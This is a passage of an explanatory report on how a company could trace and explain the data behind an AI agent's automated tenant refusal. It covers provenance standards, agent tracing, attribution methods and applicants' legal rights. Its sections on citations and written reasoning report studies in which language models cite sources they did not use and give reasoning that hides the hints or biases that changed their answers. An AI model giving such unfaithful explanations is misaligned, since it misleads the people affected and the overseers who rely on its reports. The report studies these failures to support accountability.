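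| **Quebec** | Yes | If another business supplied the data | Yes, with the principal factors | Yes | Yes | For access to data, but not for reasons or review |
| **United Kingdom** | Yes | Yes, if available | Yes | Yes | Yes | For access to data, but not for reasons or review |

Among the laws already in force, Quebec's gives Ana one of the clearest ways to see the page, because it requires the company to disclose the information it used in a fully automated decision like her refusal. A UK access request should also reveal the page, and an EU one probably would too. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would require disclosure only if a screening firm had supplied the page.

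In all these places, Ana would first have to think to ask. Colorado's August draft would improve on this by requiring the company to tell her, within 30 days of the refusal, that it had inferred an unstable income partly from a report of a redundancy. She could then request the name of the website.

The company might still try to leave out a page that the other woman had posted herself, because Colorado's definition of personal data excludes government records and information that a company reasonably believes the person has made public. This argument would be much weaker if her former employer or a newspaper had published the page.

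The company could also say that it no longer knows which pages its agent read. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, that would not be a valid excuse, because a company does not comply if it cannot explain how its system used someone's personal data.

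## How can a system record the data behind a conclusion?

The letting company can reliably tell Ana which pages its agent read only if its software recorded them at the time. Running the agent again later is a poor substitute, because it might choose different searches and the pages might have changed. To record an agent's work, engineers can draw on two older techniques: provenance standards, and monitoring tools that help find faults by logging what a program does.

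### The PROV model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a general vocabulary for provenance. In this model, an entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a bank statement, a web page or a score. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as a program's web search. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, organisation or piece of software. This is broader than the usual meaning of "agent" in AI, so the letting company and its AI agent are both agents in PROV.

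Four relations do most of the work. An activity "used" an entity, and an entity "was generated by" an activity. An entity "was derived from" another if the earlier one influenced it, and it "was attributed to" the agent responsible for it. (Attribution in PROV therefore identifies who is responsible, and does not estimate how much an input changed the result.)

Three activities led to Ana's refusal:

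| Activity | What it used | What it generated |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a web page to the applicant | Ana's name from her form (D1), and the page about a redundancy (D3) | "Applicant made redundant" |
| Assessing her income | Her form (D1), her bank statement (D2), the note of her earlier enquiry (D4), and "applicant made redundant" | "Income unstable", 0.70 |
| Applying the cut-off | "Income unstable", 0.70, and the cut-off of 0.50 | The refusal |

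Each row contains several PROV statements, such as "the assessment used D2" and "'income unstable' was generated by the assessment". The company can add that the inference "was attributed to" its AI agent, which acted on the company's behalf. Together the statements form a graph in which the points are entities, activities and agents, and the links are the relations between them.

A query can trace this graph backward. It starts at the refusal, finds the activity that generated it, and lists everything that activity used. It then does the same for each item on the list. After three activities, it reaches D1 to D4 and the cut-off. The query stops there because the record contains no activity that generated them.

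On the way, the query passes through "applicant made redundant". This looks like a fact in Ana's file, but the graph shows that a matching step produced it using only her name and a web page. Ana could see at once that this step was wrong.

The company can also follow the graph forwards. If it learns that D3 is about another woman, it can list everything that came from D3, namely the claim about redundancy, the score and the refusal. It then knows what to reassess after deleting D3.

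This depends on how finely the software divides the work. If the agent matched the page and scored Ana's income in a single call to a language model, the graph would show four items going in and "income unstable" coming out. The false match would have happened inside that one activity, so no query could find it.

"Was derived from" needs particular care because, as W3C points out, an activity may use one thing and generate another without the second deriving from the first. A painter may mix some paint and never put it on the canvas, and the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, if the agent opened D3 and ignored it, the assessment used D3 but the score did not derive from it. Software that automatically writes "was derived from" for every page an agent opened will therefore overstate the connection. PROV does not specify how to establish a derivation, so somebody has to test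 separately whether an item mattered.

Because an entity must have fixed aspects, a web page that the agent read in March is a different entity from the same page after a newspaper corrected it in April. If the record contains only the web address, Ana might find a page that no longer mentions a redundancy, so the company would have to keep a copy of what the agent read.

One extension of PROV, GDPRov, hosted by the ADAPT Centre in Ireland, describes how an organisation plans to handle consent and personal data, then uses PROV to record what it did. Anyone comparing the plan with the record for Ana's letting company might find that the plan didn't include searching the web for applicants' names.

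### Datasets, columns and records

A provenance record can be accurate but too coarse to help Ana. If the company tracks provenance by dataset, it might record that its table of scores comes from a table of applications, a table of bank transactions and a collection of web results, which is true for every applicant. If it tracks provenance by column, it might record that the "income risk" column depends on the "employment status" column, which would at least tell Ana what to ask about. She would learn that her own employment status came from D3 only if the company tracked provenance for individual records.

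Database researchers have defined exactly what provenance means for a single record. Suppose the company used a fixed rule instead of an AI agent, and flagged any applicant with a redundancy report, or with both irregular deposits and an enquiry about a short lease. Ana would be flagged on either ground.

Why-provenance, which Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan defined in *Why and Where* (2001), identifies sets of records that are each enough to produce the result. For Ana's flag these are D3 alone, and D2 with D4. How-provenance, from *Provenance Semirings* (2007) by Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen, also records how the records combined. It multiplies records that the rule needs together and adds alternatives:

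flag = D3 + (D2 × D4)

Replacing a record with 0 and the others with 1 shows what happens if the company deletes that record. With all the records present, the formula gives 1 + (1 × 1) = 2, because there are two ways to reach the flag. Without D3 it gives 0 + (1 × 1) = 1, so the flag stays. Ana would know before she complained that deleting the redundancy report would not remove the flag.

Such a formula exists only because the rule is explicit. A language model that reads D1 to D4 together follows no written rule, so a record can list the model's inputs but not which combinations of them would have been enough to support the conclusion.

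### Lineage tools for ordinary data

Many companies already record lineage for their databases. OpenLineage, an open standard, describes data processing in terms of jobs, runs and datasets. A job is a process that a company repeats, such as a nightly import of tenant-screening data, and a run is one execution of it. When a run starts and finishes, the software sends an event that identifies the job, the run, and the input and output datasets. A server collects these events and connects them into a graph, since one job's output is often another's input. An optional extension adds links between columns.

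If a faulty import recorded the wrong employment status for hundreds of people, OpenLineage could help the company identify the import and every table it affected. It does not normally track individual rows, so it would be less useful for finding the one web page behind Ana's score. It also suits processes where engineers choose the sources in advance, whereas Ana's agent chose its sources as it worked.

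### What an agent's trace contains

The nearest thing to a common format for agent traces comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. A trace consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, with its start and end times and usually a link to the larger operation it belongs to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for running an agent, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers retrieving documents, calling a model and using a tool.

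The conventions leave out most of what Ana would want to see unless the company chooses to record it:

| Step | What the trace normally contains | What the company must opt in to record |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web for Ana's name | The tool's name, the time, and any error | The search terms and the results |
| Retrieving the note about the lease | The time and, where applicable, an identifier for the data source | The query and the documents retrieved |
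| Assessing her income | The model's name, and how much text it read and wrote | Its instructions, the text it read, and its answer |

A company could follow the standard and still have a trace that shows its agent ran a web search at 10:14 but not that it searched for Ana's name or found D3. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default because it is often large and sensitive, and storing it can be expensive or conflict with privacy rules. For live systems with these problems, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting only references in the trace. This would serve Ana well, provided the company kept the content for as long as the references.

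Companies that opt in may still record different things, because the conventions keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a span for retrieving documents that was added only in version 1.40. OpenTelemetry has moved the conventions to a new repository, according to its *Moved* notice. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reports that the new repository also covers memory operations, but that the conventions still have the status "Development".

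OpenTelemetry's spans show the order and nesting of operations, but not which data went into which result. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds those links by extending PROV to AI agents. It represents each tool use and each call to a language model as an activity, and prompts and responses as entities. It also records the model's name, provider and settings. Developers mark the functions they want to track and wrap their language model calls in a recording program, which saves the inputs and outputs as the agent runs.

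The test case was metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each layer of a part as the machine prints it, a simulation predicts how different settings would affect the next layer, and an agent chooses which settings to use. Each decision feeds into the next, so an error can spread through thousands of layers. Souza and colleagues worked through five queries on a workflow that imitates this one. One query traces a decision back to the first sensor data. Another traces a faulty decision back to its cause and forward to what else it affected. Users can type such questions in plain language.

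A letting company could use the same structure, with the bank statement in place of the sensor data. The five queries show that the graph has a suitable structure for tracing a decision, but Souza and colleagues did not measure how complete the record was or how much recording slowed the system. The method also covers only what developers have marked. If they forgot to mark the web search tool, D3 might appear in a prompt with no record of its source.

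### What recording costs

Few measurements exist of the overhead that recording this data adds. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a security prototype that checks an agent's tool calls against a provenance graph before allowing them. In three test scenarios, all the checks together took less than a millisecond, while one call to a language model usually takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds. The graphs were small, with tens of tool calls and hundreds of pieces of data, so the result may not hold for an agent that has been collecting memories for years.

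The figure also covers only the time spent checking. In *From Rights to Runtime*, an opinion piece on privacy engineering for agents, Navaie says constant tracing adds computing, storage and operating costs, and suggests keeping traces compact and recording only a sample of low-risk events. Sampling could be a mistake in Ana's case, because the engineer who sets the sampling rate probably sees looking up a name on the web as low-risk, and that step brought in another woman's redundancy.

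### Execution graphs and evidence graphs

A fuller scheme comes from Wang and colleagues, whose survey of agent traces represents an agent's run as an execution graph with nine types of link. They group the links by the evidence needed to establish them. Four of the nine are enough to show the idea:

| Link | Example from Ana's case | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The agent opened D3 | The software logs it |
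| Derive | "Applicant made redundant" restates D3 | Someone compares the two texts |
| Depend on | D3 changed the score | Someone runs the assessment again without D3 |
| Support | The salary on D1 is evidence of a steady income | Someone judges what the content shows |

The survey also labels each link by its origin. Software may have logged the link during the run, a person or a model may have inferred it afterwards, or the agent may have declared it. A declared link, such as the agent citing the deposits as its reason, is the weakest. Without these labels, a reader could mistake the agent's claim about itself for something the software logged.

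Wang and colleagues recommend that companies log each step and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay a run and on people who judge the evidence by an agreed procedure. Recording every word the model processes costs more and still does not show whether D3 changed the score or whether it was good evidence.

An evidence graph is a second view of the same run. It leaves out the links that show use and dependence and keeps those that show whether one item supports, contradicts, invalidates or restates another. In Ana's evidence graph, the salary on D1 would count against "income unstable", and the two deposits might slightly support it. D3 would not support it, but the execution graph would still show D3 going into the assessment. By comparing the two views, a reviewer could find the items that went into a conclusion without being evidence for it, which are the ones a company should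 worry about.

An ordinary timestamped log would help Ana a great deal. If it contained the search for her name and a copy of D3, she would recognise the mistake without any graph. Some practitioners think such logs are cheap and good enough, so richer structures are unnecessary. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper about AI research agents, points out, however, that logs record actions and outputs, but not why an agent made a choice or how the evidence supports a claim. Richer structures matter more when no single item is obviously wrong, or when there are thousands of steps to look through.

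The survey treats memory as part of the same record. When an agent stores something, it should also store the source, the time, which agent wrote it, the evidence for it, what the agent did to the original and any later changes. The record should distinguish raw observations from inferences. When the agent later retrieves the memory, the trace should show what prompted the retrieval and how the agent used the memory. With this record, the company could delete D4 and find every conclusion that drew on it.

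All the memory systems that Wang and colleagues rated at least partly support recording what they write and retrieve, but none fully handles conflicts between memories or fully checks memories against evidence. None of the benchmarks in their survey tests the whole chain from source to outcome. The team had no independent second rater, so individual scores could be debated, but the gaps are large.

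The survey also found no mention of a way to reveal tampering with the records in the descriptions of monitoring and provenance systems it reviewed. One well-known way is for each log entry to include a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. Detecting tampering matters to Ana because the letting company keeps the log and has an interest in what it shows. Fingerprints would not prove that the company had logged everything.

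### Where the chain breaks

Even a careful record can lose the connection between a conclusion and its source at several points.

Summarising memories can remove the data behind a conclusion. Suppose the company's agent tidies its notes every month, and merges D4 with a later question about parking into "Ana is looking for something temporary". If it deletes the original notes, nobody can check whether the summary is fair. A link from the summary to those notes allows this check only while they exist. Deleting a note may also leave its information in a summary. Navaie therefore argues that a system should carry a deletion through to summaries, search indexes, caches, partners' tools and backups, and confirm to the person when this is done.

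Many agents find stored text using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. The agent converts its question into numbers too, and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. A person cannot read an embedding, so the system must keep an identifier that leads back to the original text. Even then, the trace may contain only the identifier and a relevance score. Ana could learn that the note about her lease scored 0.87 for a question about stable income, but not why the system treated the two as related.

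When the agent uses an outside tool, the company usually can't record what happens inside the other firm. If the agent asks a tenant-screening service about Ana and gets back "medium risk", the company can log the question, the answer and the time, but only the service knows what data the answer was based on. OpenTelemetry also warns that the model provider named in a span may not be the one that ran the model, because some services pass requests on to others. Navaie recommends a register of approved tools that lists what data each receives, how long it keeps them, and how people can exercise their rights there. Ana could at least use it to find out whom to ask next.

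Messages between agents can turn a guess into an apparent fact. One agent might search the web and report "applicant was made redundant" to a second agent that does the scoring. The second agent's trace records this message only as an input. Both traces need a shared identifier to connect them, and the message should link to D3. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a similar chain from source data to action, with an entry for every handoff between agents. Wang and colleagues found far fewer works on tracing between agents than on tools or memory.

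The hardest break to repair is in the model's training. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain that a language model does not store its training data as such. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and by default these do not link back to the texts that shaped them. If the model tends to treat irregular deposits as a sign of trouble, it may have learned this from any number of documents. The company can record which model it used, and the developer can publish a list of training datasets, but neither would show Ana which texts led the model to judge her deposits as it did.

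Training can also hide a source that would otherwise appear in the trace. If the page about the redundancy was in the training data, the model might connect Ana's name with a lost job without opening any page. The trace would then show a false claim about Ana without listing D3 as its source.

### Turning the record into an explanation

Ana is unlikely to want a graph, but software can write explanations from one, as Trung Dong Huynh, Luc Moreau and colleagues showed in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (2021).

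Researchers working with the UK's Information Commissioner's Office built an example system that makes automated loan decisions and records their provenance in PROV. They then worked out which explanations the law might require and for whom. For each explanation, a query finds the relevant part of the provenance graph, and the software turns the result into sentences. They put the system online as a demonstration.

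In Ana's case, a query could look for any data behind "income unstable" that she had not supplied herself. A template could then turn the result into a sentence more informative than the company's whole refusal, such as "We also used a web page about a redundancy, which our software found by searching for your name."

In a later paper on the method (2022), Huynh and colleagues used it in two applications and found that each sentence of explanation took as little as two hours to develop. The company can then reuse that sentence for every applicant.

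Templates have the advantage that their gaps can be filled only from the record. A language model summarising the same graph could write more flexibly, but it might add a reason that is not there. However, templates answer only the questions their designers expected, and they repeat any error in the record. If the graph contained "applicant made redundant" with no link to D3, the software would show Ana a clear sentence stating that she had lost her job.

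### What the AI Act requires companies to log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Navaie suggests that companies use one trace both to meet this requirement and to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR. This would be efficient, but the two laws do not require the same content.

The logs required by the AI Act are for the organisations that run and supervise the system. They must help to identify risks and major changes, and help the provider to monitor the system after selling it and the deployer to monitor it in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Authorities can request a provider's logs, but Article 12 does not entitle an affected person to see them.

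The Act also does not specify that most systems' logs must contain the data behind each conclusion. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to pick out a person in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that led to a match, and which people checked the result. Someone wrongly identified could learn a great deal from such a log, but an employer's log for a recruitment system might comply while recording much less.

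Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, these duties do not apply yet, and they may never cover tenant screening. If a log contains personal data, an affected person can ask for them under Article 15 of the GDPR, as the customer in *Pankki S* did, but only while the log exists. Suppose Ana applied for a job in 2028 and asked for her data eight months after the employer rejected her. If the employer had deleted the log after six months, she would get only what was left in her file, which might be the words "applicant made redundant".

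## How can anyone tell which data changed the conclusion?

The agent read Ana's form (D1), her bank statement (D2), the page about another woman's redundancy (D3) and the note of Ana's earlier enquiry (D4). Even a complete log would not show which of these led to her score of 0.70. To find out, the company has to run a test or use a method that estimates the test's result.

### Removing one item at a time

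The most direct test is to remove one item and run the assessment again, which is called leave-one-out attribution. Suppose the company does this with Ana's file and gets the results below. It keeps D1, the form, in every run because without it there is no application to assess.

| What the agent reads | Score | Fall from 0.70 | Result with a cut-off of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.70 | – | Refused |
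| Everything except D2 | 0.65 | 0.05 | Refused |
| Everything except D3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Accepted |
| Everything except D4 | 0.68 | 0.02 | Refused |

The company refused Ana because of the redundancy page. The bank statement and the lease note raised her score slightly, but removing either one alone would not have changed the decision.

The company should run this test on saved copies of the items and repeat only the scoring, not the searches. A language model can give different scores for identical input. If Ana's score typically varied by about 0.05 between runs, a few runs would be enough to confirm the fall of 0.30, but the company would need about fifty runs of each version to distinguish a fall of 0.02 from chance.

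The company also has to decide whether to delete an item or replace it. An applicant with no bank statement may look suspicious, so deleting the bank statement (D2) does not show how the two irregular deposits affected the conclusion. To test that, the company should keep the statement and replace the deposits with regular ones.

### When two items contain the same story

Suppose the agent also buys a report on Ana from a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people. The report, D5, only repeats the story from the web page, so the score stays at 0.70.

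| What the agent reads besides D1, D2 and D4 | Score |
|---|---|
| D3 and D5 | 0.70 |
| D3 only | 0.70 |
| D5 only | 0.70 |
| Neither | 0.40 |

Removing either copy now changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both zero credit, although the story still caused the refusal. The company could truthfully tell Ana that she would have been refused even without the web page. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents, where an agent loses all its credit if a clone can do its work.

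The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids this. Computing it means adding the items one at a time, recording how much each changes the score, and averaging each item's changes over every possible order. D3 raises the score from 0.40 to 0.70 if it is added before D5 and changes nothing if it is added after, so its average effect is 0.15, as is D5's.

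For *n* items, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of items that does not include item *i*, and the sum covers every such set. v(S) is the score when the agent reads only the items in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the items in S arrive before item *i*. If D1, D2 and D4 always stay in the file, only the two copies count as items, so *n* is 2 and each fraction is ½:

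φ(D3) = ½ (0.70 − 0.40) + ½ (0.70 − 0.70) = 0.15

According to *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four standard conditions. Two of these are that the shares add up to the whole effect and that items which always contribute equally get equal shares.

The score stays at 0.70 without one copy of the redundancy story and falls to 0.40 without both. The result is easy to misread, however, because subtracting 0.15 from 0.70 leaves 0.55, which wrongly suggests that Ana would have failed even without the story. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) does the same calculation for two identical AI models and concludes that the Shapley value cannot detect redundancy, because each model gets half the credit even though either could be dropped.

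The shares also shrink as the number of copies grows. If ten items in Ana's file repeated the story, each would get 0.03, less than the 0.05 that her bank statement got from leave-one-out. Splitting an item into parts can instead raise its total credit. In an example from *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026), two data providers are both essential, so each gets half the credit. If one provider splits its data into two parts that are both essential, each of the three pieces gets a third, and that provider's total rises to two thirds.

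Ana would learn most if the company removed the items that repeat the redundancy story all together. To do that, the company has to know which items are copies. A provenance graph could show this if the broker had recorded its source.

The number of runs is another problem, because *n* items form 2ⁿ different sets. The company would need 16 runs to cover every combination of D2 to D5, but more than a million for 20 items. It could try a random sample of orders instead. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared the two methods for choosing which passages to give a language model, and found leave-one-out reasonable when computing power is limited, but less accurate and less robust.

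### Attributing a statement to passages

A language model's context is the text it receives before it answers, including its instructions and any documents. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem of context attribution, the task of finding the parts of the context that led a model to write a particular statement, whether or not those parts support it.

Their method would work on Ana's file as follows:

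1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of sentences, with an even chance for each, and calculate the probability *p* that the model would still write "income unstable". Repeat this, for instance 32 times.
3. Convert each *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is easier to model because it is not confined between 0 and 1.
4. Fit a formula that predicts this number by adding up a weight for each sentence that was present. The fitting procedure favours formulas in which most weights are zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.
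5. Use each sentence's weight as its attribution score.

In one example, the method took 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have taken 98. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in documents, and the method ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. It should therefore be good at finding a single page with a large effect, such as D3.

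If D5 were also in the file, some of the random deletions would remove both copies, so each copy would get roughly half of their joint effect. But a formula that only adds up weights cannot represent the fact that either copy is enough on its own. The company would also need the model's probabilities, which it might not have access to if it rented the model from another firm.

Newer methods try to reduce the computation needed. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the leave-one-out result for every word or word fragment in a prompt. The number of model evaluations required depends on how much error is acceptable, not on the length of the prompt. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly as parts of its context are gradually faded out, and tests on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, were consistent with that assumption. The method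 needs access to the model's internal calculations. Because it estimates leave-one-out results, it would still give zero to each of two copies.

In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) work with models that read documents and a question, then return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. A letting company could use such a model to score tenants. The researchers measured leave-one-out effects on about 45,000 training questions. They then fitted a formula that predicts these effects from the model's attention, the internal numbers that determine how much it draws on each part of its context. Once fitted, the formula adds only 2–7% to the time a decision takes, while leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long.

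Jevidence learned from leave-one-out but was better than it at finding the passages that people had marked as evidence for the right answer. On two models that Cheng and colleagues examined closely, Jevidence led by only 1.2 and 4.6 percentage points when deleting a single marked passage noticeably changed the model's answer. It led by 20 to 42 points in other cases, such as when the document repeated the evidence or the model did not need the document.

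Jevidence often found the evidence for the right answer even when the model had answered wrongly. This helps someone who wants relevant evidence, which is what Cheng and colleagues set out to find, but it could mislead someone who wants to know what influenced the model. In Ana's case, Jevidence might highlight the salary on her form, which is good evidence about her income, although the redundancy page had determined her score.

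All these methods can also miss what a model learned in training. For *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), Trinh, Zhu and Szyller trained three models on a set of documents. They gave each model a context that mixed passages from those documents with passages it had not been trained on, and adapted four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to tell the two kinds apart. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

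The methods were not designed for this task, so their failure is not very surprising, but it confirms that a low score is ambiguous. Deleting a passage from the context does not delete what the model has learned from it, so if the model had learned about the redundancy during training, deleting D3 might barely change Ana's score and the page would look harmless.

### Do citations show what a model used?

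The company could ask its agent to cite a source for every claim about Ana. This would take much less work than rerunning the assessment, but it would help only if the citations showed what the agent had relied on.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim and faithful if the model relied on the source. A model can write an answer from memory and cite a page that happens to agree with it. Most tests check only correctness. For example, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes earlier results in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search.

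Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with smaller models and a better control. They gave a model five passages and had it answer a question, citing one passage for each sentence. They then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked the question again.

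In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, citing an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead. The model switched citations in this way for 9% to 15% of the cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

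A citation that moves in this way was based on the wording of a passage. But one that stays in place may still point to a passage the model did not use, so these percentages do not count every unfaithful citation. They are also hard to compare with the 57%, which came from a much larger model and a test whose results were counted differently.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for a cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of its internal state between the runs to see which parts controlled whether it added a citation. The decision relied heavily on whether the document and the question contained the same name, and seemed partly separate from the process that produced the answer.

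The experiment used only one small model and simple factual questions, but if the letting company's model works similarly, it could cite D3 because the page contains Ana's name, even if the page didn't affect her score.

### Does the written reasoning show it?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The company might keep this text and treat it as the explanation for Ana's score.

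*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether a model's reasoning mentions what changed its answer. Young gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint such as a user's suggested answer. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. In an earlier study with the same types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

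These rates depend partly on who judges the text. In other work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers, a larger difference that may matter more to Ana. If the company deleted the reasoning and kept the answer, it would usually lose the acknowledgement.

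*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports similar gaps in decisions about people. In one example, a model rejected a janitor's loan application, citing an income of $156,564 as a possible sign of fraud. When the application described the janitor as African American, the model treated the same income as a strength and approved the loan. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that application. In a hiring test with the model QwQ-32B, adding Spanish to a CV changed some decisions about an IT job that did not require it, but the model's reasoning mentioned the language only 11.8% of the time.

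Stated reasons still have some value, and some of them can be tested. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked six models to choose between profiles, such as those of two films, and explain the choice. If a model said it rejected a film because the profile named no director, he added a sentence naming the director and asked again. The odds that the choice changed were about 3.6 times as high as when he added an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

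The content of the reason was only part of the explanation, because even the irrelevant sentence had more effect on the profile the model had criticised than on one it had not mentioned. So if the agent says that Ana has no proof of a regular salary, the company could add her payslips and rescore her, but it should also try adding an irrelevant document of similar length.

### Data in the model's weights

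The model's weights, or parameters, may also have affected Ana's score. Deleting items from her file cannot show which training documents shaped those weights. To measure one document's effect exactly, the developer would have to retrain the model without it.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They use the model's loss, a number that is higher when the model finds a piece of text less likely. If a developer removed document *z* from *n* training documents, the loss on the statement "income unstable" would change by approximately:

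(1/n) × ∇L(statement)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(statement) shows how the loss on the statement changes as each weight changes, and ∇L(*z*) shows the same for the document, *z*. H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights, which determines how far the weights would move without *z*. If the result is positive, removing the document would make the statement less likely.

The calculation requires the weights and the training documents. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Roger Grosse and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In their tests, influence was usually spread over many documents. It also fell almost to zero when a document contained the key phrases in the opposite order, so the estimate for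 a page could depend on whether it mentioned Ana's name before or after the redundancy.

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that influence estimates can become unstable when developers train a model in several stages with different data and goals, as they usually do. An estimate for one web page among billions of documents would therefore be weak evidence that the page affected Ana's score.

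OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, instead searches the training data for passages that appear word for word in a model's answer, and shows the documents that contain the longer and more distinctive ones. It searches trillions of words and word fragments in seconds. Such tracing is possible because the institute publishes the training data of its OLMo models. Most leading developers do not publish theirs, and Hohensinner and colleagues point out that nobody can connect weights to their sources unless the developer discloses both.

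OLMoTrace might find the original article if a model wrote a whole sentence about the redundancy. It would find nothing useful for "income unstable", because that phrase could come from many documents, and it would miss an article that described the redundancy in different words. Its developers also warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output.

DebugLM trains a model to name the dataset behind its answers. Developers label each training example with its dataset, and the model learns to give the right label after its answer when a prompt begins with a special code. Mo and colleagues trained two 8-billion-weight models this way on five datasets, covering subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. On new questions, both models named the right dataset about 96% of the time. When developers blocked one dataset, the models refused nearly all questions related to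 it and still answered the others.

A separate, smaller model trained to sort answers by dataset did slightly better, at about 98%, without access to the weights of the model that wrote them. DebugLM's score therefore does not prove that it traces causes, because an answer's subject and style may be enough to identify a dataset. Mo and colleagues tested this by restricting answers to a single letter. DebugLM still usually named the right dataset, while the methods that depended on the answer's wording failed. But DebugLM could still have identified the dataset from the question, and the researchers did not remove a dataset and retrain the model in this test.

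Its labels would be much too broad for Ana in any case. A label such as "web pages" would cover the redundancy story along with millions of other documents. Mo and colleagues decided against labelling individual examples because of the cost, and because a model's behaviour usually comes from patterns across whole datasets. Broad labels make sense for a developer who wants to remove a faulty dataset, but one person can't use them to show that a particular page about them mattered.

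The company could test, without any training data, the narrower question of whether Ana's name affects her score. It could delete D3 and D5, replace her name with an invented one throughout her file, and score her again several times. If the score consistently changed, the model had learned to associate something with her name. The test would not show whether that was a fact about Ana, the story about the other woman, or a stereotype about people with names like theirs.

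## What evidence lets a person show that a conclusion is wrong?

If the letting company reran Ana's assessment without the page about the redundancy (D3), it would know that the page had decided the outcome. Ana would still need evidence to prove to the company, an authority or a court that refusing her was a mistake. The explanations companies can produce most easily are often poor evidence of this.

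### Grounds for revoking a decision

Huang and Grote limit contestability to the information a person needs to demand a review, while Alfrink and colleagues include a procedure for human intervention. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, says such a procedure needs accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress.

Huang and Grote point out that recourse, meaning advice on getting a better result next time, has to be about things a person can change, such as savings. The facts that help someone contest a decision are often ones they cannot change, such as race or age, so one explanation will rarely serve both purposes. Recourse also assumes that the company and the applicant are cooperating, while someone contesting a decision has to consider that the company may prefer the error to stay hidden.

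Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and their definition requires only the first. If the woman on the web page were twenty years older than Ana, that should trigger a review. To get the refusal overturned, Ana might also have to show that the page had changed her score.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail. People may get no reason for the decision, or a reason but no evidence to check it against. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or an appeal with no standards for deciding who wins. Finally, they may win, but nobody corrects the record. Most rules about explanation address only the first failure. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 still cannot check the score or find out what would have changed it.

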